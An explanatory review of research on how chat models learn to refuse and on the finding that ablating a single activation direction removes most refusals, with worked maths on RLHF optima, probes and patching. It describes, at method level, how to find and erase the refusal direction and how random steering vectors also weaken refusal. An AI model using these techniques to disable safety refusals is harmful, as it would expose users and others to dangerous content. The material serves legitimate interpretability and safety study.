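# RLHF and the single refusal direction in language models: evidence and rival accounts

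## How chat models are trained to refuse, and what a direction inside them is

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. Part of the training teaches it to refuse some requests. When asked for help with a crime or a weapon, it typically apologises and says it cannot assist. The best-known method for teaching this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to score well on a reward derived from human preferences. Researchers disagree about what this training does inside a model. In 2024, researchers found that erasing a single direction in a model's internal activity stops most refusals. The finding suggested that RLHF and similar methods add only an override that blocks harmful answers and leaves intact whatever would produce them. Rival explanations are that training makes many small changes throughout the network, or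 that it shifts the character the model plays. The evidence comes from comparing models at different points in training and from arithmetic on their internal numbers, so this section explains both.

### From base model to chat model

Every chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. All later training is called post-training. Companies seldom publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, built for ordinary chat, started from a base model trained on about six trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Besides raw text from the web and books, the training data included instructions and worked reasoning, which were part of a middle phase of 100 billion tokens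 meant to prepare the model for post-training. Base models of this generation have therefore trained on some assistant-like text, which complicates any comparison that assumes they have not.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model, still by next-token prediction, to produce those responses. To teach refusal, the collection pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with real answers. The objective in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) is to minimise

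$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{answer})$$

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text. A refusal with probability 0.01 costs 4.6 and one with probability 0.9 costs 0.1, so the pressure is greatest where the model is still far from refusing. The weight α sets the balance, and a larger value buys safety at some cost in usefulness.

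Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In RLHF, people rank answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score them so that the gap between two scores predicts the ranking. In the usual form, a gap of 2 points means about an 88 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and raises the probability of the preferred ones relative to the others. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this saves work because the model doesn't generate new answers during training.

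Olmo 3 uses DPO. Many of its preferred answers simply come from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family. A GPT model judges the answers in another set. So, strictly speaking, Olmo 3 never goes through RLHF.

Last comes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and this check takes the place of the learned reward model, which is how *OLMo-Detect* (2026) distinguishes the method from RLHF. Olmo 3 also mixes in general chat, for which another language model supplies the score. The counts and scores that Ettinger and colleagues give for the 7B Instruct model are these:

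| Stage | Prompts | Safety prompts among them | Safety score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 89.5 |
| DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | 89.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | no safety category | 87.6 |

The score is near 90 after SFT and barely changes afterwards. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a similar pattern in a smaller related model, OLMo 2 1B. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, while every released version from SFT onward refused nearly all of them.

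The pattern is less clear in the reasoning version of Olmo 3. At 32 billion parameters, its safety score was 64.8 after SFT and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 83.6 when the team extended the run to 2,300 steps, again with no safety category in the training mix. Refusal can therefore change at stages other than the one where a developer teaches it. Later training can also weaken it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that refuse at similar rates after SFT but differ in the last stretch of pretraining, where one received safety-related text and the other ordinary web text. DPO on general preference data reduced refusals in both, but more in the model with the web text. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles had the same effect. The losses can be small. In *Tulu 3* (2024), whose safety prompts Olmo 3 reuses, the 405-billion-parameter model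 scores 87.7 on safety after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 at the end.

Not all developers keep to this order. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts RLHF last, after SFT and six rounds of other reinforcement learning, because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game. RLHF is also the first stage there that explicitly scores the final answer for harmful content. OpenAI teaches safety behaviour in both SFT and reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how, for GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the older choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that withholds dangerous detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful but plainly unsafe answer scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, and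 a refusal with moderately useful alternatives might score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. OpenAI's safety overview of the later GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

In debates about the override idea, people tend to use "RLHF" loosely for all of this. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They classed the Qwen and Yi families as aligned by fine-tuning and the Gemma and Llama families as aligned by preference optimization. All of the models went through safety fine-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, by whatever method.

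### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. In OLMo 2 1B the list has 2,048 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, 16 in this model, and each layer works on it twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes the result. Neither step replaces the list. Each computes something and adds it on:

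$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x \text{ and the earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, that output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An experimenter who alters the stream partway through the model alters the input to every later layer.

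Chat models also wrap each user message in fixed marker tokens. Arditi and colleagues looked for their direction at the markers between the message and the reply. This is a natural place to look for refusal because the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started to reply.

### A concept as a direction

An activation with 2,048 entries is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show how to find a direction. Suppose a model's activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference-in-means method subtracts the second average from the first, which gives (3, 4), an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing the arrow by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1.

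For example, the activation (2, 1) has a dot product with the unit arrow (found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results) of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Its projection, the part that lies along the direction, is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Directional ablation subtracts this projection, leaving (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the direction is zero. Steering instead adds the full arrow (3, 4) to (2, 1), which gives (5, 5) and raises the dot product with the unit arrow from 2 to 7. Ablating (5, 5) also gives (0.8, −0.6), because the two activations differ only along the direction that ablation removes.

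Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (2, 1) and (3, 4) it is 10 / (2.24 × 5), or about 0.89. Unlike in two dimensions, two arrows drawn at random in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. At 2,048 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 is then well above chance even though the arrows mostly point different ways, and a cosine near zero is weak evidence of anything. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) records this objection to studies that took perpendicular directions as a sign that a model keeps two concepts separate.

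### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is a contested hypothesis. It grew out of an observation about early word models, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a sum: an activation is $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept present. If that held exactly and the vectors did not overlap, erasing one direction would delete one concept and leave the rest alone, but both conditions are strong.

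Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that models represent all features as directions. It already has counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version, that models represent some features as directions, is unfalsifiable because a defender can always reply that a failed case isn't one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same.

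Lee and colleagues propose fixing the claim by limiting it to a specific model, place in the model, feature and set of inputs. The claim should also specify whether the feature can merely be read from the activations or whether the model's output depends on it. This distinction matters a great deal for refusal, because a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ could be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses.

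One of three tools that recur in the evidence is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that an experimenter trains to read some property off a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in another form. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes on a model of the board game Othello that were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99 per cent at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

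Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers copy the activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a model on a true statement about a city and on a false one, then reran the false one with a single activation copied from the true run. If the answer changed from "false" to "true", that location in the model carried the relevant knowledge.

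A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

### Why refusal became the standard test case

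Refusal suits these methods unusually well, partly because it is easy to score. Refusals use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. A reply with none of these phrases may still be gibberish or harmless, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. Labunets used WildGuard, another model, to score both refusal and harm. Training like GPT-5's makes scoring harder still, because a reply that gives general guidance but withholds the dangerous specifics is neither a refusal nor full compliance.

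Refusal is also common across chat models from different families. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and without intervention the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Researchers can therefore easily test whether a result from one model holds in another.

Models mostly learn to refuse during post-training, so a base model and its chat version can be compared to see refusal before and after. The difference is one of degree, since base models sometimes refuse too. Much else in a model differs little between the two versions. Du and colleagues found that factual knowledge is stored in almost the same places in both, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher between the maps of those locations in the Llama 3.1 8B family.

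## What the single-direction claim says

The idea that RLHF is only a thin override combines several claims, and an experiment that supports one may have no bearing on the others. The claims are easy to conflate partly because of the vocabulary used to describe them.

### Two opposite uses of "suppress"

Researchers use the word "suppress" for two operations with opposite effects. Safety training suppresses harmful answers by making the model refuse, while directional ablation suppresses the refusals, after which the harmful answers may return. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the word for training when it reports the view that safety fine-tuning is often a suppressive "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, use it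 for ablation when they write of suppressing the refusal direction. A phrase like "RLHF suppresses a direction" therefore reverses the single-direction claim, which is that training makes harmful requests produce activity along the refusal direction and ablation removes that activity.

The word also leaves open whether the ability to give harmful answers has been removed or is intact but overridden. The two look the same from outside, since a chat model that declines to explain how to make a poison may or may not know how. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, also includes an intermediate level at which training has weakened the knowledge but some of it is still recoverable.

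*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a practical test to distinguish concealed abilities from erased ones. If a prompt, a password or some other trigger brings an ability back while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, training had only concealed it. If no such trigger works, the ability counts as erased, even though a little further training may restore part of it.

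### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument for a single-direction override has four premises:

1. One direction controls refusal in the trained model.
2. That direction stands for refusing itself.
3. Safety training created the direction or strengthened it.
4. Apart from refusal, training left the model as it was, including its capacity for harmful answers.

The conclusion is that safety training is an override along one direction.

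Arditi, Obeso and their co-authors, whose 2024 experiments started the debate, claim much less than this. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a post that previewed their paper, they proposed that many kinds of harmful request all activate one intermediate "should refuse" feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is active. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should cause them. The second prediction could hold without the first, because adding a direction might cause refusals even in a model that normally refuses by some other mechanism. "Control" in the first premise means that both predictions hold.

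The post explicitly makes no claim about what the direction represents. It might be "harm" or "danger", or something with no human name. The ideas behind the third and fourth premises appear only in a footnote, where the team cites recent research suggesting that fine-tuning tends to "nudge" existing circuitry and doesn't seem to build new circuits. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) state the fourth premise more firmly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, writing that RLHF and similar methods discourage a model from using undesired capabilities but leave them intact.

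The fair comparison for "as it was" is a model that went through the same post-training without the safety examples. The base model is not quite right because it may continue a question with more questions, and post-training teaches it to answer. If a chat model gives a clear, helpful reply to a harmful request after ablation, the knowledge probably comes from pretraining, but the tendency to answer comes largely from post-training. If all four premises hold, erasing the refusal direction should turn the chat model into something close to the model trained without safety examples.

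### How each premise could fail alone

Suppose training had built three refusal directions, each able to cause a refusal without the others. All three might represent refusal and come from safety training, and the rest of the model might be untouched. Erasing one would still achieve little, because the other two would keep producing refusals, so no single direction would control the behaviour. Some models may work this way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found no single direction that removed refusals from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and left its text coherent.

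The premise about meaning could be false even if the others are true. The direction might represent danger, training might have strengthened it, and the model might refuse whenever it is active enough. Erasing it would then stop refusals just as well as erasing a direction for refusing. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could ask the ablated model whether a request is dangerous. If the model has lost only its refusals, it should still answer correctly, even while complying with the request, but if it has lost its representation of danger, it should do badly. Reblitz-Richardson argues more generally that the ease of removing refusal does not show what the decision to refuse depends on.

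The direction might also exist before safety training. Base models learn from text in which people turn down requests, so a base model could already have a full-strength direction for refusing. Safety training would then only need to connect harmful requests to it. Ablating the direction in the finished chat model would give the same result either way, so testing the third premise requires examining the model before safety training.

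Finally, a developer could create a refusal direction and delete dangerous knowledge in the same training run. Training would then have produced a single direction that represents and controls refusal, but the model would no longer be able to give harmful answers.

In each of these cases three premises hold and one fails, so no premise follows from the other three. A successful ablation supports the claim that one direction controls refusal, but the full conclusion also requires separate arguments for the other premises.

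### The optimum of RLHF

The mathematics of RLHF seems to offer a shortcut to the fourth premise, because the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

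Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model gives that answer, and r(x,y) the reward for it. The starting model is π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving. The model that scores best on this objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

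The best model's probability for each answer is the answer's starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Take a starting model that complies with some harmful request 90 per cent of the time and refuses otherwise. Let a refusal earn 1 more unit of reward than compliance, and let β be 0.2. The factor in favour of refusal is exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148.4. Compliance keeps its weight of 0.9, and refusal goes from 0.1 to 14.84. The new probability of compliance is

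$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+14.84}\approx 0.057$$

So compliance falls from 90 per cent to about 5.7 per cent. It doesn't fall to zero because removing the last few per cent would increase the penalty more than the reward. If the reward is 0 for compliance and 1 for refusal, the average reward at the optimum is 0.943 and the penalty is 0.392, for a net score of 0.551. A model that never complied would have an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.461, for a net score of 0.539.

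More training lowers the compliance rate further. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that repeating the procedure, with each round starting from the previous round's result, has the same optimum as dividing β by the number of rounds. After two rounds, compliance in the example would be about 0.04 per cent. No finite reward makes it exactly zero, because an exponential is never zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a developer who wants a model never to produce some output can define the target differently, multiplying the probability of every forbidden answer by 0. Dropping the penalty would also bring compliance to zero if refusals earned the highest reward, but the ideal model would then give only its highest-scoring answer or answers,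 and in practice training without the penalty makes text less fluent and less varied.

The optimum does look like an override, because it makes harmful answers less likely but preserves the relative probabilities of those that earn the same reward. Suppose the 90 per cent compliance consisted of one harmful answer with probability 60 per cent and another with probability 30 per cent, both earning the same reward. After training, their probabilities would be about 3.8 and 1.9 per cent, which is the same two-to-one ratio as in the starting model.

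But the formula specifies only the probabilities of outputs. It contains no layers, activations or directions, so any internal arrangement that yields the right probabilities satisfies it. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction. They treat the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and argue that choosing the target distribution is a separate problem from finding a way to produce it. One way they give to produce it is to filter the model's answers without changing the model.

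Filtering can produce the distribution in the worked example exactly. If we draw 1,000 answers from the starting model, about 900 comply and 100 refuse. Keeping every refusal and a random one in 148 of the compliant answers leaves about 6 compliant answers out of 106, which is 5.7 per cent again, without changing anything inside the model. Training could reach the same figure by adding a single refusal direction or by slightly altering thousands of weights. If the reward did not distinguish useful harmful answers from useless ones, training could also reach it by damaging the knowledge behind harmful answers, so that the remaining 5.7 per cent were equally probable but useless.

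Lee, Foote and their co-authors showed that models with similar outputs can still differ internally. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model further until its outputs almost matched those of the English-only model. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

Another problem with using the penalty as evidence that RLHF preserves the base model is that π_ref, in the standard procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, is the model after supervised fine-tuning. If that stage has already taught refusal, as in Olmo 3, the penalty also discourages moving away from the refusals. The worked example starts from a model that complies 90 per cent of the time because its supervised fine-tuning left refusal to later training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian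 Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that the algorithms used in practice optimise approximations to it. The 5.7 per cent is therefore the ideal result, and real training may end above or below it.

### Three imagined models

Override and removal are easier to tell apart in models whose construction is known. Suppose a developer trains two chat models to refuse questions about a certain poison, and also deletes everything one of them knows about it. We can call that one the deletion model and the other the refusal-only model. Both apologise and decline when asked about the poison.

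If one direction controls refusal in both models, erasing it stops both from refusing. The refusal-only model then answers correctly, because it never lost the knowledge. The deletion model also answers, but it has only general chemistry knowledge left, so its answer is probably vague, or fluent and wrong.

A count of refusals would show the same complete success in both cases. Scoring the replies for harmful content helps, but confident but wrong instructions might be scored as harmful. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to check whether the answers are correct, and ideally compare them with those of an otherwise identical model that never had safety training.

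If correct answers appear after ablation, the knowledge must already have been in the model, because subtracting a projection from its activations cannot teach it chemistry. A lack of correct answers is less conclusive, because training may have deleted the knowledge or the ablation may have damaged it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) calculates this damage geometrically. When two features have directions with cosine similarity ρ, erasing one direction leaves the other with a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of its length. At a cosine of 0.6, four fifths of the length remains. If the directions are exactly opposite, nothing remains, even though the features may have different meanings. A refusal-only model whose chemical knowledge happened to lie along the refusal direction would therefore look just like the deletion model after ablation.

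Real models may fall between these two. In the small networks that Samanta and colleagues studied, training on other outputs could weaken a feature even when no part of the training objective targeted it. Safety training might likewise weaken some dangerous knowledge by accident. The closest real counterpart to the deletion model is a model that never had the dangerous knowledge, because its developers filtered such material out of the pretraining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models of this kind that resisted 10,000 steps of later training on text about biological threats.

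A third imagined model shows that a single refusal direction may reveal little about the mechanism behind it. The model's attention steps contain 60 attention heads (units that work in parallel within a step) that respond to harmful requests. Some respond to weapons, some to fraud, and many to a mixture, but on a seriously harmful request each adds 0.05 to the activation along the same refusal direction. The model refuses whenever the total reaches 2. With all 60 heads active, the total is 3. Silencing any one head lowers it only to 2.95, and the model keeps refusing until 21 heads are silent. Directional ablation removes all 60 contributions at once, because the residual stream adds them together.

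Safety training might have adjusted all 60 heads, but an experimenter who only ablated the direction would find a single point of control and might conclude that training had made a small, local change. Training could still have overridden the model's harmful knowledge while leaving all of it intact, but the override would be thin only in the sense that it occupies one dimension of the activations, regardless of how much of the network training changed.

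Something like this seems to happen in practice. Before Arditi and his co-authors turned to directions, they looked for the individual components responsible for refusal and found a rough circuit that gave them little insight. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to dozens of attention heads, and the strongest accounted for only about 12 per cent of the heads' measured contribution. Siu and colleagues describe the mechanism in four other models as sparse, because they could reproduce most of the effect of ablation by intervening on 28 to 48 per cent of the attention and MLP steps before the layer they chose. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since a single attention step contains many heads and even 28 per cent of the steps is a sizeable part of the network.

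## What happens when the refusal direction is erased or added

Arditi and colleagues tested the first premise, that one direction controls refusal, by erasing and adding the direction in their 13 chat models. In most cases, erasing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. It is harder to establish how the models normally produce refusals, because an intervention can change a model's behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use.

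### One vector from many candidates

For each model, Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless instructions. From these they computed a difference-in-means vector for each combination of layer and marker token between the user's message and the reply. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

To choose among them, the team tried each candidate on 32 new harmful prompts and 32 new harmless ones, and measured how likely the model was to start its reply with a typical refusal. They picked the vector whose erasure most reduced this likelihood on the harmful prompts. The vector also had to cause refusals on harmless prompts when added, and barely change the model's predictions on those prompts when erased.

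They also ruled out vectors from the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may represent a single word such as "I", which opens many refusals, and erasing it could stop refusals just by making that word hard to produce. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that was trained only to make refusal-opening words more probable and that acted just before the model's output step. Such a vector can produce refusals without affecting anything earlier in the model.

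Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that the model refused with requests that it did not. A harmful request that the model answers is therefore grouped with the harmful requests under the first method and with the non-refused requests under the second.

### The two operations

Directional ablation changes an activation x as follows:

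$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

Here r̂ is the chosen vector scaled to length 1, and r̂r̂ᵀx is the projection of x onto it. If x = (2, 1, 2) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting it from x gives (0.8, −0.6, 2). The third entry stays at 2 because r̂ is 0 there.

Addition uses the vector r at its original length:

$$x' = x + r$$

Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and every token, but added it only at the layer it came from. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), which applies the same operations to mistaken refusals, keeps this asymmetry. It works because a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream for later layers to read, whereas an erasure at one layer lasts only until a later layer writes along the direction again. The word "single" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper therefore refers to the number of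 directions, not the number of places where they intervened. In Llama-3 8B, they erased the direction at all 32 layers, both before and after the attention step, for every token.

### What the models did

The team tested the erasure on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Llama-3 8B refused 95 per cent of them before the erasure and 1 per cent after it. The share of its replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent. Adding the direction made models more likely to refuse harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B objected that yoga could be dangerous when the team asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health.

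Erasing the refusal direction has also weakened refusal in newer models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), erasing one difference-in-means direction raised the rate of harmful replies from 1 to 65 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 20 to 80 per cent in Qwen 3 1.7B.

The effect appeared both in model families aligned by preference optimization (Gemma and Llama) and in those aligned by supervised fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi), so it is not specific to RLHF. Any explanation based on a learned reward, or on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, would have to account for the same weakness in models trained only on examples of refusals. The result fits the evidence from Olmo 3, whose safety score was already near its final level after supervised fine-tuning.

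Arditi and colleagues built the erasure permanently into the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction while the model runs. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics barely changed, but every model scored lower on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The team suggests that such questions come close to the topics that models learn to refuse. A model that corrects a conspiracy theory is partly declining to go along with the question, so losing refusals might lower the score even if the model's knowledge is intact. The lower score is also compatible with the direction carrying some information about falsehood or caution.

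The results for Llama-2 are harder to fit with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. After the direction was erased, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent of requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. That was without a system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation). With its default system prompt, it complied with only 22.6 per cent. The larger Llama-2 models complied even less with the prompt. The Qwen models, by contrast, complied at similar rates with and without theirs.

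Llama-2's default prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful and unethical answers, while Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. After the erasure, Llama-2 may have declined harmful requests because its prompt told it to. If so, the direction would control the default refusals that come from safety training, while a written instruction could still produce refusals by another route. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), models whose safety-derived direction had been ablated also still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were problematic for other reasons, such as being incomplete.

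### Selection and scoring

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because erasing it stopped the models from refusing and adding it made them refuse without good reason. "Necessary" needs qualifying, since the Llama-2 models still refused most requests with the direction erased when their system prompt told them to.

The team chose the vector from 160 candidates because it had these effects, but a lucky choice cannot explain results this large. The 100 test prompts played no part in the selection, and if the vector had no real effect, Llama-3 8B would still have refused about 95 per cent of them, give or take a few points. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, because the search shows that an effective vector exists but not that it is the only one, or the one closest to what the model computes. The search also rejected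 vectors whose erasure disturbed harmless prompts, which is partly why erasing the chosen one caused only small losses on general benchmarks.

The scores can also mislead. After the erasure, Llama-3 8B used a stock refusal phrase in 1 per cent of its replies, but Llama Guard 2 classified 15 per cent as safe. At least 14 per cent of the replies therefore contained no stock refusal phrase but were still classified as safe. Counting phrases could also misclassify harmful replies as refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes replies from a steered Llama 3.1 8B that open with a disclaimer and then provide the harmful content.

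Using two scores addresses much of this, and a fall from 97 to 15 per cent is too large for modest scoring errors to explain. But neither score measures whether the harmful answers are correct, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than that the model's dangerous knowledge is intact.

### Would any direction do?

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* tests whether almost any disturbance stops refusal by erasing random directions. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, erasing as many as ten did not change the refusal rate. In Qwen 3 1.7B, however, erasing random directions raised the rate of harmful replies from 22 to 45 per cent, so in a small model a fair part of the effect of erasing the refusal direction may come from general damage to the model.

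This control is weak because erasing random directions hardly changes the activation. Activations in Qwen 3 8B have 4,096 entries, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically carries only 1/64 of an activation's length. Ten together carry about 5 per cent. The model's stability therefore shows only that very small changes do no harm. A fairer control would change the activation as much as erasing the refusal direction does.

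*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies abstention, a broader behaviour than refusal, in which a model declines to answer because a question is ambiguous, beyond its knowledge or unsafe. Adding increasing amounts of the abstention direction changed how often the models declined. Adding random vectors of the same length produced no clear trend, although this control used only one run.

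Larger random vectors can weaken refusal. Korznikov and colleagues added them to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at between half and three quarters of the length of an average activation. Before steering, the models complied with none of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts. Across random vectors and prompts, Llama 3.1 8B then complied in 4.6 per cent of trials and Qwen 2.5 7B in 3.8 per cent. These figures exclude incoherent replies, which the judge counted as safe, and Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1 per cent. Llama complied in 13 per cent of trials with requests about fraud or deception, but in only 0.1 per cent with requests for sexual content. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, three random vectors had no effect at moderate lengths, but one of them partly disabled refusal once it was longer than the activation.

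The size of an added vector can therefore weaken refusal by itself, but it cannot explain the main result. Erasing the refusal direction made Llama-3 8B give unsafe replies to 85 per cent of harmful prompts. On the same prompts, random vectors produced unsafe replies about 5 per cent of the time in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Korznikov and colleagues also tested only harmful requests, so their work gives no reason to think that a random vector would make a model refuse a harmless one, such as a question about yoga.

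Korznikov and colleagues also infer from two results that steering interferes with how a model forms the decision to refuse, rather than simply pushing against an existing refusal direction. Some of the vectors that broke refusal came from a sparse autoencoder, and these had almost no cosine similarity with a known refusal direction. Random vectors did the most damage in the early and middle layers and little in the late ones.

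Even if they are right, the refusal direction could still be the final step in producing a refusal. A random vector might disrupt the later attention heads that detect harmful requests. Those heads would then no longer add their usual activity along the refusal direction, and the model would comply. The random vector would have worked through the refusal direction despite being perpendicular to it. Testing this would require measuring the activity along the refusal direction in later layers after adding the random vector.

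### Pathways that the model does not normally use

A more technical objection comes from a form of activation patching in which researchers copy only part of an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can produce exactly the expected change in output through a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units. It copies its input into units 1 and 3 and leaves unit 2 at zero. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so the output always equals the input. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect it but is always zero.

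An input of 5 gives the hidden values (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). If we copy the component along the direction midway between units 1 and 2 from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention has used the idle copy of the input in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, but the output changes just as it would if this direction carried the input.

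Ablation can mislead in the same way. Erasing that direction from (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is −5 + 5 = 0. Erasing unit 3, which carries the signal, also gives 0, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the two erasures apart.

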